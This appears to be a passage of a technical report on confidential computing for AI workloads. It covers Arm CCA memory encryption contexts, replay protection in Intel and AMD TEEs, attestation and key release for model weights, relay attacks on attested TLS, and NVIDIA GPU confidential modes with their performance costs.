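All Realms share one encryption context in the baseline design, but Memory Encryption Contexts (MEC) give each Realm its own. The processor tags every memory access with an identifier, which the encryption unit uses to select a key or tweak. For cloud servers that run many Realms at once, Arm recommends identifiers of at least 12 bits, which is enough for 4,096 contexts.

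Suppose a page of memory belongs first to Realm A and later to Realm B. If the realms share an encryption context, the encryption at that address stays the same when the page moves to B. An attacker on the bus could record A's ciphertext, wait until B owns the page, and write the ciphertext back. The processor would decrypt it correctly, and B would read A's old data. With MEC, the realms have separate contexts, so the old ciphertext would decrypt to junk.

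MEC also limits the damage from some firmware bugs. If the RMM mistakenly mapped Realm A's page into Realm B, the processor would decrypt it with B's context, and B would get junk from main memory. The protection is incomplete because the caches hold unencrypted data, so the RMM still has to clear a page from the caches when it takes the page away from a Realm.

MEC doesn't add integrity or freshness protection. Within a single Realm, writing the same data twice to one address produces the same ciphertext, and old ciphertext that an attacker puts back there still decrypts correctly.

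Sometimes two Realms need to share memory, for example to use a single copy of a program. Arm's *Realm Management Extension (RME) and Memory Encryption Contexts (MEC) example software flows* (2024) describes a second, "alternate" context that a Realm can use for this. Each Realm has only one alternate context, so it can't encrypt the memory it shares with each of several partners separately. The Realms would also need to authenticate each other first, which the Security Model doesn't yet cover.

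The firmware already supports MEC. Arm's tutorial *Use memory encryption* starts a simulated machine with a December 2025 build of the RMM, which detects MEC and gives each new Realm its own context. Because MEC is optional, a customer who wants it has to check that the chip supports it.

### When a page needs scrubbing

Scrubbing makes the old contents of memory unreadable, usually by overwriting them, before someone else uses that memory. Whether a page needs scrubbing depends on where it will be reassigned and whether the encryption context changes.

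Arm always requires scrubbing when a page moves from one Realm to another. Without MEC, the new owner of an unscrubbed page would decrypt the previous owner's data correctly. MEC can allow a quicker method, in which the Monitor gives a context a new tweak and everything encrypted under the old one immediately decrypts to junk. In Arm's example code, the RMM overwrites a page before giving it to a new Realm only if the previous context is still valid. Skipping the overwrite could save a lot of time when a Realm that held hundreds of gigabytes of model weights shuts down.

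A page that returns from a Realm to Normal world changes context, so the host sees only scrambled data. But the scrambling is deterministic, so if the same data were at the same address on two occasions, the host would see the same scrambled value and could conclude that the data had not changed. The 2021 Security Model recommended scrubbing the page in this case. In the current system architecture, Arm requires software to scrub the page rather than rely on the change of context.

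Arm also recommends scrubbing pages that go the other way, from Normal world to a Realm. Otherwise, the host could fill a page with values of its choice before handing it over. The Realm would read a scrambled version of those values, but the host could make it read the same scrambled version again.

After a restart, the new key makes overwriting unnecessary.

Arm recommends that software scrub memory with random data or with unique values from a counter. The 2022 firmware prototype and Arm's 2024 example code both used zeros. Zeros remove the old data, but they always encrypt to the same ciphertext at a given address, so someone who has seen that ciphertext once can recognise zeros there later. On a machine with separate contexts for each world, the host would read a scrambled version of those zeros.

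### Why servers gave up replay protection

All five properties were once available in ordinary desktop and laptop computers with Intel's first SGX processors. These processors encrypted enclave memory in counter mode. *SecScale* (2024) explains that the processor kept a counter for each block of data and increased it at every write. A MAC protected the integrity of the data, and the changing counter ensured that the same data had a different ciphertext each time it was written.

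Most of the counters had to be in main memory, where an attacker could replay them along with the data. Intel prevented this by arranging the counters in a tree. Each group of counters has its own counter at the level above, and this repeats up to a root inside the processor. An attacker who replays a block, its MAC and its counter would also have to replay the counters at every level above, and can't change the root. Before the processor trusts a block, it checks the counters on the path from that block towards the root, stopping early if it reaches one it has already verified and kept on the chip.

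The tree limited the size of SGX's protected memory and slowed access to it. Enclaves shared 128 or 256 MB. On the 128 MB version, programs could use only 93.5 MB, according to *Security, Performance and Energy Trade-offs of Hardware-assisted Memory Protection Mechanisms* (2019), since the counters and check values took up much of the rest. The same study cites earlier measurements in which reading and writing at random addresses was up to ten times slower. These limits were acceptable for a password manager, one of the uses Intel had in mind. But a language model with eight billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 16 GB for its weights, over 160 times the 93.5 MB available.

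The storage cost is easy to estimate for a server. The processor moves memory in lines of 64 bytes. An 8-byte MAC for each line adds 8/64, or 12.5%, which is 128 GB for every terabyte of data. Suppose each line also has an 8-byte counter, and each level of the tree has one counter for every eight below it. The counters then take

1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7

of the size of the data, or another 146 GB per terabyte. Together, the MACs and counters would need about 274 GB.

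The tree also gets deeper as memory grows. In Intel's design, each added level multiplied the protected memory by eight. Going from 128 MB to 1 TB, an increase of 8,192 times, therefore takes five more levels unless the processor stores more counters on the chip. In the worst case, each added level requires another read from main memory before the processor can verify the data.

Intel's engineers removed the tree from server versions of SGX. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) describes the change. These versions use the same kind of memory encryption as the rest of the machine, with a separate key for enclaves. The slowdown fell to a small delay on each memory access, and a two-processor server could offer enclaves up to about 1 TB of memory.

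The tree had also stopped some software attacks, so Intel needed other defenses against them. One concern was aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same memory cell. Software blocked from an enclave's usual address might reach the same data through the other one. To detect this, Intel used a spare bit in error-correcting memory to mark whether an enclave had written each line. Ordinary software that reads an enclave's line gets a fixed value. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software wrote, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. The bit can't reveal aliases when both addresses are inside the enclave region, so trusted firmware checks for those at startup.

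Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that server SGX gave up some protections. According to their comparison, it still protects confidentiality and integrity and prevents replay against software attacks. Against hardware attacks, it protects only confidentiality, and a footnote limits this to an attacker who sees the ciphertext once and not while the system is changing the data. Server SGX therefore protects against attacker C but not against an attacker D who keeps observing the ciphertext.

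The trade made large confidential workloads practical, and given the tree's overhead, Intel probably couldn't have offered a terabyte of protected memory without it. The weakness is hard to fix later because the encryption unit is part of the processor. *TEE Anchor* points out that client SGX resisted this kind of attack because its encryption varied with every write, but Intel has discontinued client SGX, partly for performance reasons. The paper concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic as of 2026.

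### What TDX and SEV-SNP provide

Intel's TDX restores some of the protection that server SGX lost. It encrypts memory with AES-XTS, using different keys for different virtual machines. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor chooses which key applies to which memory, but for protected virtual machines, Intel's trusted TDX Module does.

TDX also introduced a MAC for each 64-byte line, as *TME-Box* (2024) describes. If the check fails, the processor either raises an error or returns a fixed pattern, so that software can't study the ciphertext. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) lists integrity as well as encryption among the protections of TDX memory. Integrity protection has to be switched on in the machine's configuration. It will probably catch an attacker on the bus who alters a line, but because it doesn't include a tree of counters, it won't detect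 an old line put back with its old MAC.

With AMD's SEV-SNP, a security processor on the chip generates a separate key for each virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) reports that the "Milan" generation of AMD's server chips uses AES-128 in XEX mode, while "Genoa" and later chips can use AES-256 in XTS mode. A customer can refuse to run on anything weaker than AES-256 in XTS mode.

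Asad and colleagues also list integrity among SEV-SNP's guarantees, but by integrity they mean access control, not a MAC. The processor checks its reverse map table, which records who owns each page, and blocks a hypervisor that tries to overwrite or swap a customer's pages. The block works only on requests that pass through the machine's checks. If a device on the memory bus changes the ciphertext, the processor decrypts the result and continues without detecting the change.

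SEV-SNP also differs in letting the hypervisor read the ciphertext of a customer's pages, because its ownership check covers the hypervisor's writes but not its reads. The encryption is deterministic, so researchers have inferred data from the ciphertext using software alone, with no device on the bus. Newer AMD chips have an option called ciphertext hiding, which blocks those reads.

| Design | Separate key or tweak for each enclave or virtual machine | Detects physical changes to memory | Detects physical replay | Lets the host read ciphertext |
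|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client SGX | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Server SGX | No | No | No | No |
| Intel TDX | Yes | Yes, if integrity is on | No | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | No | No | Yes, unless ciphertext hiding is on |
| Arm CCA baseline | Only with MEC | Optional | Optional | No |

An AI company that rents a server with any of the last four designs should therefore assume that anyone with physical access to the running machine could replay its memory, unless the chip maker documents stronger protection. Asad and colleagues state the resulting trust assumption for SEV-SNP, which is that the customer distrusts the company that operates the hypervisor but trusts the company that houses the hardware not to attack it physically. In today's clouds, these are usually the same company.

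## Attestation and the release of keys to protected code

A customer who asks a cloud provider to start a Realm gets back a network address, which doesn't show what is running there. The provider could have started an ordinary virtual machine instead and could read everything the customer sends. It could also have started a real Realm with an altered operating system that forwards each prompt to the host. The hardware would still protect that Realm's memory, but it wouldn't stop the operating system from forwarding the prompts.

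Attestation lets the customer detect both tricks before sending anything secret. It depends on four things:

- A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or configuration, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte changes.
- A reference value is the measurement that the customer expects.
- A verifier is the program or service that checks the attestation. The relying party, here the customer, acts on the result and may also do the checking.
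- A hardware root key is a private signing key that belongs to one chip and never leaves its protected hardware. The manufacturer vouches for the matching public key.

### How a Realm gets its token

Arm calls its signed statement an attestation token. *Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token* (Frost, Fossati and Mandyam, 2026) divides it into a platform token, which describes the chip and its firmware, and a Realm token.

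The process starts when the machine powers on. A small isolated subsystem boots before anything else and holds the hardware root key, which Arm calls the platform attestation key. As the rest of the firmware loads, the bootloader hashes each component and sends the result to this subsystem. This is known as measured boot. Software can extend a stored measurement but can't overwrite it:

M_new = H(M_old ‖ H(component))

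Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings, and M starts at zero. Altered firmware can still run, but it can't erase the measurement that the bootloader took of it.

The subsystem also derives a second key pair, the Realm Attestation Key (RAK), and passes the private key to the RMM. It then signs a platform token that contains the firmware measurements and a hash of the RAK's public key. Islet, an open-source implementation of the RMM, fetches the private key and the platform token once, when it starts.

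When a customer wants to check a Realm, they send it a challenge, which is a random number they have never used before. Software in the Realm passes the challenge to the RMM, which puts it in a Realm token along with the Realm's measurements and signs the token with the RAK. The customer receives both tokens:

Platform token = Sign_PAK(firmware measurements, H(RAK_public))

Realm token = Sign_RAK(Realm measurements, challenge, RAK_public)

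The hash of the RAK links the two tokens. Without it, an attacker could take a platform token from a genuine chip and attach a Realm token signed with their own key. Chip designers may leave out the RAK. In that version, the RMM hashes the Realm's details and the subsystem signs the hash as part of the platform token.

The challenge stops an attacker from reusing an old token. WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs Meta's AI models on users' messages inside AMD confidential virtual machines, originally lacked this protection. Its attestation reports contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the client, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and TLS keys and kept using them indefinitely.

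### What the verifier checks

For a CCA token, the verifier has to confirm that:

1. the signature on the platform token matches the public key on record for that machine;
2. the RAK in the Realm token matches the hash in the platform token;
3. the signature on the Realm token matches the RAK;
4. the challenge is the one the customer sent;
5. the machine is in its "secured" state, because debugging modes can expose protected memory;
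6. the measurements match the reference values.

The verifier needs outside information for the first and last checks. *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (Deshpande and Fossati, 2026) proposes a standard format for supplying it. The platform token contains one identifier for the chip's design and another for the individual machine, and the verifier uses them to look up the right public key and firmware measurements. For the Realm, the only mandatory reference value is the Realm Initial Measurement, which covers the Realm's memory and settings before it starts running.

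The platform token also shows whether the chip has memory encryption, integrity protection and replay protection, and whether it supports Memory Encryption Contexts. A customer worried about replay on the memory bus can therefore refuse to use a chip that doesn't prevent it. Each manufacturer encodes this field in its own way, so the verifier needs the manufacturer's documentation to read it.

### Releasing the key to a model's weights

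Suppose an AI company wants to run a private model on a rented server. It encrypts the weights with a key K and uploads them to the provider's storage. It keeps K on a key broker, a machine it controls that releases K only to a Realm with an approved measurement.

The company builds an image containing an operating system, the software that serves the model and a small program that fetches K. It calculates the image's initial measurement and gives this to the broker. The rest takes five steps:

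1. The provider starts the image in a Realm, which generates a new key pair. The private half stays in the Realm's memory.
2. The Realm contacts the broker, which replies with a random number n.
3. The Realm computes c = H(n ‖ public key) and requests a token with c as the challenge.
4. The broker checks the token, recomputes c and compares the measurement with the approved one.
5. The broker encrypts K with the Realm's public key and sends it back. The Realm decrypts K and uses it to load the weights.

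The host carries all these messages but can't get K from them. If it changes the program that fetches K, the initial measurement changes. If it substitutes its own public key, c no longer matches. If it replays an old token, the token contains the wrong n.

The initial measurement covers only what was in memory when the Realm started. If the serving software is on a separate disk, the host could alter it there. The company can prevent this by putting a hash of the disk in the image and having the operating system check it. Alternatively, the Realm can measure each program before running it and add the result to one of four extendable measurements in its token. The broker can rely on those later measurements only if it trusts the code that made them, so it still needs the initial measurement.

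A Realm loses its memory when it shuts down, so it must fetch K again after each restart. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* contrasts this with how programs usually get secrets in Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing fleets of servers. A program there presents an identity that the Kubernetes control software gave it, and anyone who controls that software can give the same identity to a different program.

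Another approach does without a broker. Ferro, Sisinni and colleagues, in *DICE-anchored Realms on Arm CCA*, propose deriving keys from the measurements themselves. Each layer of software gets a secret computed from the layer below:

S_N = F(S_{N−1} ‖ M_N)

Here M_N is the measurement of layer N, F is a one-way function, and the first secret is built into the chip. If anyone changes the Realm or the firmware beneath it, the Realm gets a different key and can't decrypt the weights. A legitimate software update or a move to another machine also changes the key, so the method is better suited to the devices Ferro and colleagues have in mind, such as industrial gateways, than to a cloud service that moves models between servers.

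### What a valid token proves

A token that passes every check shows that a genuine chip running the listed firmware started a Realm with this content and these settings, and that the Realm was still running when it received the challenge.

Attestation is reliable only if the hardware root key stays secret and the firmware works correctly. In September 2026, two research teams showed that they could forge attestation reports. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) did this on Intel TDX with a device on the memory bus, and *Mior* (2026) did it on AMD SEV-SNP with software alone.

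A genuine token also leaves several things open:

- **Bugs in the code.** The measurement identifies the code, including any flaws in it. An attacker who exploits one after the Realm starts doesn't change the initial measurement.
- **Where the machine is.** Arm's token identifies the machine, but not its owner or location. The server could be in a guarded data centre or in an attacker's workshop with a device on its memory bus.
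- **Who can reach the inputs.** The host still supplies the Realm's network traffic and disk data. If the provider decrypts users' TLS connections before passing them to the Realm, its staff can read every prompt on the way in.

### Diversion attacks on attested TLS

The remedy for the last problem is to end the TLS connection inside the TEE. In ordinary TLS, the server presents a certificate that links its name to a public key, then signs part of the opening handshake with the matching private key. This tells the user who runs the server, but not what software it runs. Attested TLS also identifies the software. Intel's *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes an early version called RA-TLS.

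RA-TLS sends attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found that, as a result, neither RA-TLS nor a proposed internet standard based on the same idea verifies the server's identity. This allows what they call a diversion attack, in which an attacker who controls the network redirects a connection to any other server that runs the same software in a TEE, and the client accepts it.

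Diversion does little harm if the other server's TEE is sound, because the attacker can't read its memory either. But an attacker who breaks a single TEE, anywhere in the world, can divert other people's connections to it. Someone who buys a server and attaches a device to its memory bus could do this without going near the provider's data centre.

The same weakness affects the key broker, which would release K to any genuine Realm with the right measurement. Arm's token identifies each machine, so the broker could accept only certain ones, but it would need a trustworthy list of them. Participants in the standards discussion have asked where that list would come from. *TEE Anchor* proposes that machines also prove which organisation owns them, so that customers can reject machines outside the data centres they trust. For a public service, the simplest improvement is to check an ordinary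 certificate as well as the attestation.

### Relay attacks and the seven binding methods

Even with both checks, the certificate and the evidence might come from different machines. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) studied this second problem, known as a relay attack, in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*. They treated it as separate from diversion, assuming that diversion had been fixed and testing whether relay attacks would still work. Press reports such as SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) conflated the two attacks.

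In a relay attack, the attacker sits between the client and a genuine TEE, with a separate connection to each. The attacker gets evidence from the TEE and presents it to the client as their own. To prevent this, the protocol must tie the evidence to the keys of one connection. Sardar and colleagues state the property as follows:

If a client accepts attestation evidence that the server produced, the connection on which the client accepts it has the same key as the connection for which the server produced it.

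They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of tying evidence to a connection. Each puts different data into the signed evidence:

| Method | What the evidence includes | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's random number from the TLS handshake | Meta's Private Processing, in its earlier design |
| 2 | A separate random number from the client | |
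| 3 | A value computed from the client's first message (the "early exporter") | |
| 4 | The server's public key | |
| 5 | 2 and 3 together | |
| 6 | 2 and 4 together | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, the Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype, and Meta's updated design |
| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 together | An earlier draft of an internet standard |

All seven failed. With method 1, the attacker forwards the client's random number to a genuine server and passes the evidence back, which works because nothing in the evidence shows which connection it belongs to.

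Method 6 is harder to attack. The evidence identifies the server's public key, so the attacker also needs the matching private key, which is supposed to stay inside the TEE, to complete a handshake with the client. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina explain in *TLS and TEEs* that their confidential AI computing platform, Cocos AI, creates a new key for every connection. An attacker would have to extract that key from protected memory and also intercept the network traffic.

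Sardar and colleagues object that the key could leak in other ways. The software might have a bug, the operator might have supplied the key from outside the TEE, or a faulty random number generator might have made it predictable. They cite a flaw that could cause AMD's Zen 5 processors to return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. They argue that attestation should still protect the connection when this key leaks, and that with method 6 it doesn't.

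All of these systems send the evidence during the handshake, which limits how well they can tie it to the connection. TLS derives the keys that protect application data, such as prompts, only after the server has sent its part of the handshake, including the evidence, so the evidence can't include anything derived from those keys. The researchers proposed a fix that would tie the evidence to the keys protecting the handshake. For the stronger guarantee, they recommend finishing the handshake first and requesting the evidence afterwards. The client must hold back any secrets until it has checked the evidence.

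### How vendors and the IETF responded

The public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists this flaw in Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as CVE-2026-33697. OpenCVE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) gives it a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and lists no complete workaround. Miladinovic and colleagues accepted the findings and planned to adopt the researchers' fix, but maintained that their protocol is secure as long as the private key stays in the TEE.

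*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, September 2026) describes how other vendors responded. Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast in July. Privasys moved attestation from during the handshake to after it in September. Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable at that point. Later that month, the threat-tracking service OffSeq (2026) listed the Contrast flaw as CVE-2026-100835, affecting only versions before 1.16.0.

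The September document also notes that physical attacks on TEEs received lower severity scores or none, and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for that conclusion because manufacturers generally exclude physical attacks from what they promise to stop, and an attacker might need such an attack to steal the TLS key. Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol and left the hardware and attestation itself intact. That is correct, but a customer whose software uses the broken protocol is still exposed.

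The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the standards for TLS, has a working group called SEAT on attested connections. According to Sardar (2026), it is the first IETF group whose charter includes formal analysis. In July 2026, one vulnerable draft standard was withdrawn by its authors, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's vulnerable prototype was archived. The IETF has not settled on a replacement. Sardar and colleagues' document is an individual submission, and another group has proposed a design that combines attestation during and after the handshake.

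*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without changing applications, certificates or TLS libraries.

### Who checks the measurement

The AI company in the earlier example knew which measurement to expect because it had built the image. Someone sending a prompt to a chatbot doesn't know what the measurement should be. Their phone can confirm that the server's measurement is on an approved list, but an operator who writes the list can approve a version of the software that records every prompt.

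Reproducible builds let outsiders connect a measurement to source code. Compiling the same program twice often produces slightly different files, because the tools insert details such as the date or a folder name. Developers can remove these differences and specify the exact version of every tool. Anyone who compiles the published source then gets the same file, byte for byte, and can calculate the same measurement. Researchers can read the source knowing that it matches what the server runs.

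Few users will do this, and an operator could still give one targeted user a different version from everyone else. A transparency log makes that much harder to hide. The operator can add measurements to this public list, but nobody can remove them unnoticed. The user's app refuses to connect unless the server's measurement is on the list, so the operator can't use a malicious version without leaving a public record.

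It helps if someone other than the operator keeps the log. NCC Group (2025) reports that Cloudflare maintains the logs of signed TEE images for WhatsApp's Private Processing. Apple publishes every production build of Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests from Apple devices, to a transparency log. The devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match a logged build, and Apple provides a virtual environment for researchers to examine the software.

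A log doesn't show that anyone has examined the code. If the operator keeps the source private, researchers have to work from the compiled program, which is slower and makes flaws easier to miss. The firmware beneath the Realm needs the same scrutiny. The reference version of Arm's RMM is open source, but a provider's modified version will have a different measurement, and someone the customer trusts has to decide whether to accept it.

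## Running models on CPUs and GPUs inside the protected boundary

Once a Realm has the key to a model's weights, it can decrypt them and run the model on the processor. The weights, the prompt and the KV cache then stay in protected memory. This works for small models, but large ones need GPUs. A GPU has its own memory and firmware, and it connects to the processor over a link that the host can tap.

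### A whole model inside a Realm

In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) ran eight models inside simulated Realms. They had phones and other personal devices in mind, where the Realm protects a company's weights from the device's owner. The models ranged in size from AlexNet, a 9 MB image classifier, to TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters.

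A Realm needed 17% to 22% more instructions than an ordinary virtual machine to load a model and answer a query. For TinyLlama, the count rose from 81.9 billion to 97.4 billion. The main cause was interruptions such as timer signals. In an ordinary virtual machine these go straight to the hypervisor, but in a Realm the RMM has to handle them first. Passing data in and out of the Realm sometimes took more than twice as many instructions, but these transfers made up less than 2% of the total work.

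These figures don't show how much slower a model would run. Abdollahi and colleagues used Arm's Fixed Virtual Platform, which, like the simulator in Li and colleagues' study, doesn't reproduce a real chip's timing. On real hardware, memory encryption and page checks could slow each memory access without adding instructions. The extra instructions could also run faster or slower than average. Li and colleagues' timings came from a board without the CCA hardware, so neither study shows how much overhead a Realm will add on a production chip.

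Abdollahi and colleagues also tested whether a Realm protects a model's training data from membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a record, such as a patient's scan, tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. Models tend to give more confident answers on examples from their training data. The attacker trains a "shadow" model on similar data, so they know which examples it was trained on, and then trains a classifier to recognise the difference in its answers. An attacker who can read the target model's weights has more information, because they can also calculate how each example would have changed those weights during training.

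Inside a Realm, the attacker can only send queries and look at the answers. Abdollahi and colleagues tried the attack on two image classifiers, with three datasets and three sizes of shadow dataset. They report that the Realm reduced the attacker's success rate by an average of 8.3 percentage points: 12.4 for AlexNet and 4.2 for ResNet18. (The individual ResNet18 results actually average 4.8, which would make the overall figure 8.6.)

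The benefit varied widely. In one AlexNet test, the success rate fell from 83.9% to 50%, which is no better than guessing on an even mix of examples. In another, it rose from 57.3% to 67.9%. The Realm made the attack harder on average but didn't prevent it, and the researchers didn't try the attack on the language models.

### Why protecting only some layers has failed

Earlier TEEs on phones had too little memory for most models. OP-TEE, an operating system for TrustZone, offered 32 MB. Developers therefore put only some of a model's layers in the TEE and left the rest in ordinary memory, hoping the exposed layers would be of little use on their own. Different designs hid the first, middle or last layers.

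Abdollahi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Zhang and others broke these designs using public information. Many private models are public models that a company has trained further. An attacker can take the exposed layers, fill the gaps with layers from the original public model, and train the combination to imitate the private model's answers. The exposed weights also reveal information about the training data.

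Splitting a language model across the protected boundary would endanger prompts too. Luo and colleagues recovered a prompt almost perfectly from a single layer of the KV cache. It is safer to keep the whole model inside the boundary, including any part that runs on a GPU.

### Why large models need a GPU

A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. With 70 billion parameters and a prompt of 2,000 tokens, that is

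2 × 70 billion × 2,000 = 280 trillion operations

before the first word of the reply. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured about 1,570 trillion operations per second on an NVIDIA B300 GPU in confidential mode. At that rate, the prompt takes about 0.2 seconds. A general-purpose processor would take far longer, and it also has slower memory.

The confidential mode on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs requires a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. The virtual machine protects the prompt and weights until they reach the GPU, and the CPU and GPU protect the link between them.

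### From the virtual machine to the GPU and back

NVIDIA keeps most of this system's design private. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced it together for the H100 from patents, presentations and experiments with the open-source part of the driver. The weights and a prompt travel as follows:

1. The GPU starts in confidential mode and loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It sets aside most of its memory as a protected region, which the host can't read.
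2. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine exchanges keys with the GPU's firmware. The host carries the messages but can't work out the shared secret. Both sides derive separate keys from it for different tasks and directions, 44 in all on the H100.
3. A verifier program in the virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU. It checks the certificates back to NVIDIA, confirms that NVIDIA hasn't revoked them, and compares the GPU's measurements with reference values. The driver accepts no work until the virtual machine marks the GPU as ready.
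4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its private memory. The GPU can't read that memory, so the driver encrypts the weights again with a session key and places them in a staging buffer, which is memory shared with the host. NVIDIA calls it a bounce buffer.
5. The GPU's copy engine fetches the encrypted weights, checks that nobody has altered them, and decrypts them into the protected region.
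6. Software in the virtual machine decrypts a user's prompt, converts it to tokens and sends them to the GPU by the same route. The GPU computes on unencrypted data and keeps the KV cache in its protected region.
7. The GPU encrypts each new token with the key for the return direction and puts it in a staging buffer. The virtual machine decrypts it, converts it to text and sends it to the user over TLS.

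This link has stronger protection than the main memory of most current servers. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that both ends keep a counter, which changes the encryption with every message and makes the receiver reject replayed ones. The counters take little storage because messages arrive in order, so each channel needs only one per direction rather than one for every block of memory.

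The host also loses access to most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million register locations on an H100 in confidential mode, and 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned other values. The researchers asked NVIDIA what those registers do and why the host needs them.

### Is GPU memory encrypted?

The H100 doesn't encrypt its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is in the same package as the GPU chip. Gu and colleagues report that access control alone protects this memory. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package and probe the connections inside, which is much harder than unplugging an ordinary memory module or fitting a device beneath it. Because HBM is unencrypted, the GPU has to wipe it before another customer's virtual machine can use it.

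For newer GPUs, NVIDIA's white paper mentions keys for encrypting "GPU memories" without specifying which kind (Nertney and Mandakolathur). NVIDIA's release notes (2025) state that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU with memory chips outside its package, encrypts the traffic to those chips. The entry for the B200, which uses HBM, includes no such statement.

Yin and Wang also say that HBM is protected by access control rather than encryption. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but they measured performance and did not examine security. The evidence suggests that access control protects HBM on both Hopper and Blackwell.

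### Links between GPUs

When a model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs share the work and exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. Hopper GPUs have a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. This mode encrypts traffic to the CPU but not traffic over NVLink. No other customer shares the NVLink connections, but someone who attached a probe to them could read the data.

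Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic and lets customers share a server by dividing its GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang ran two confidential virtual machines at once on a B300 server, each with two GPUs, and each could see only its own pair. However, the host still runs the software that sets the routes through the switches. Customers can't use attestation to check that software or the routes it chose, so they have to trust the host for both.

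NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, extends the boundary to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and their connections. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus, including NVLink.

| GPU | GPU memory | Link to the processor | NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 (Hopper) | Access control | Encrypted | Unencrypted in eight-GPU mode |
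| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | Access control | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Encrypted | Encrypted | None |
| Rubin, in the NVL72 rack | Protected, by a method NVIDIA's description leaves open | Encrypted | Encrypted |

### Giving a device direct access

A confidential virtual machine needs staging buffers because it treats every device as untrusted. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is an industry standard that lets the virtual machine admit a device to its protected boundary. The virtual machine authenticates the device and checks its evidence. The device locks its configuration so that the host can't change it, and the virtual machine then lets the device read and write private memory directly. A companion standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), encrypts the PCIe link in hardware.

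This removes the staging buffer, along with the copying and the software encryption. It also means trusting the device more. With staging buffers, a GPU never accesses the virtual machine's private memory, so a flaw in the GPU's firmware exposes only what the virtual machine sent to it. With direct access, the same flaw could expose any memory the GPU can reach.

Arm's version is RME Device Assignment, an extension that lets a Realm give trusted devices access to its memory. Arm's December 2025 system architecture also covers a coherent version for devices that cache the processor's memory. The hardware keeps the cached copies up to date, so software doesn't have to copy data back and forth.

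Direct access could also speed up work across several servers. Network cards can normally read GPU memory directly through a feature called GPUDirect RDMA, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks it, so data has to pass through the CPU at each end. If the GPU and the network card both supported TDISP, they could exchange data directly inside the protected boundary.

Blackwell GPUs support TDISP, but the processor, firmware, driver and any switch on the PCIe link must support it too. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid reported that TDISP wasn't yet available for their combination of B200 GPUs and Intel processors. The measurements below therefore include the overhead of staging buffers.

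### What confidential mode costs

The table compares results from Asad and Grunseid, Yin and Wang, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. All three used Intel TDX, and each compared the same workload with confidential mode on and off. The number of simultaneous requests determines how many the GPU can process together in a batch. SGLang and vLLM are programs for serving models.

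| Source | Model and hardware | Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), eight B200s | 32 | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, four B200s | 32 | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, one B200, standard SGLang | 64 | 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B, one B200, modified SGLang | 1 to 32 | Under 1% |
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B, B300 server, modified SGLang | 4 to 256 | 1.0% to 7.5% |
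| Yin and Wang | Qwen3.6-27B, one B300, standard vLLM | 128 | 21% |
| Yin and Wang | Qwen3.6-27B, one B300, vLLM with one setting changed | 128 | 9% |

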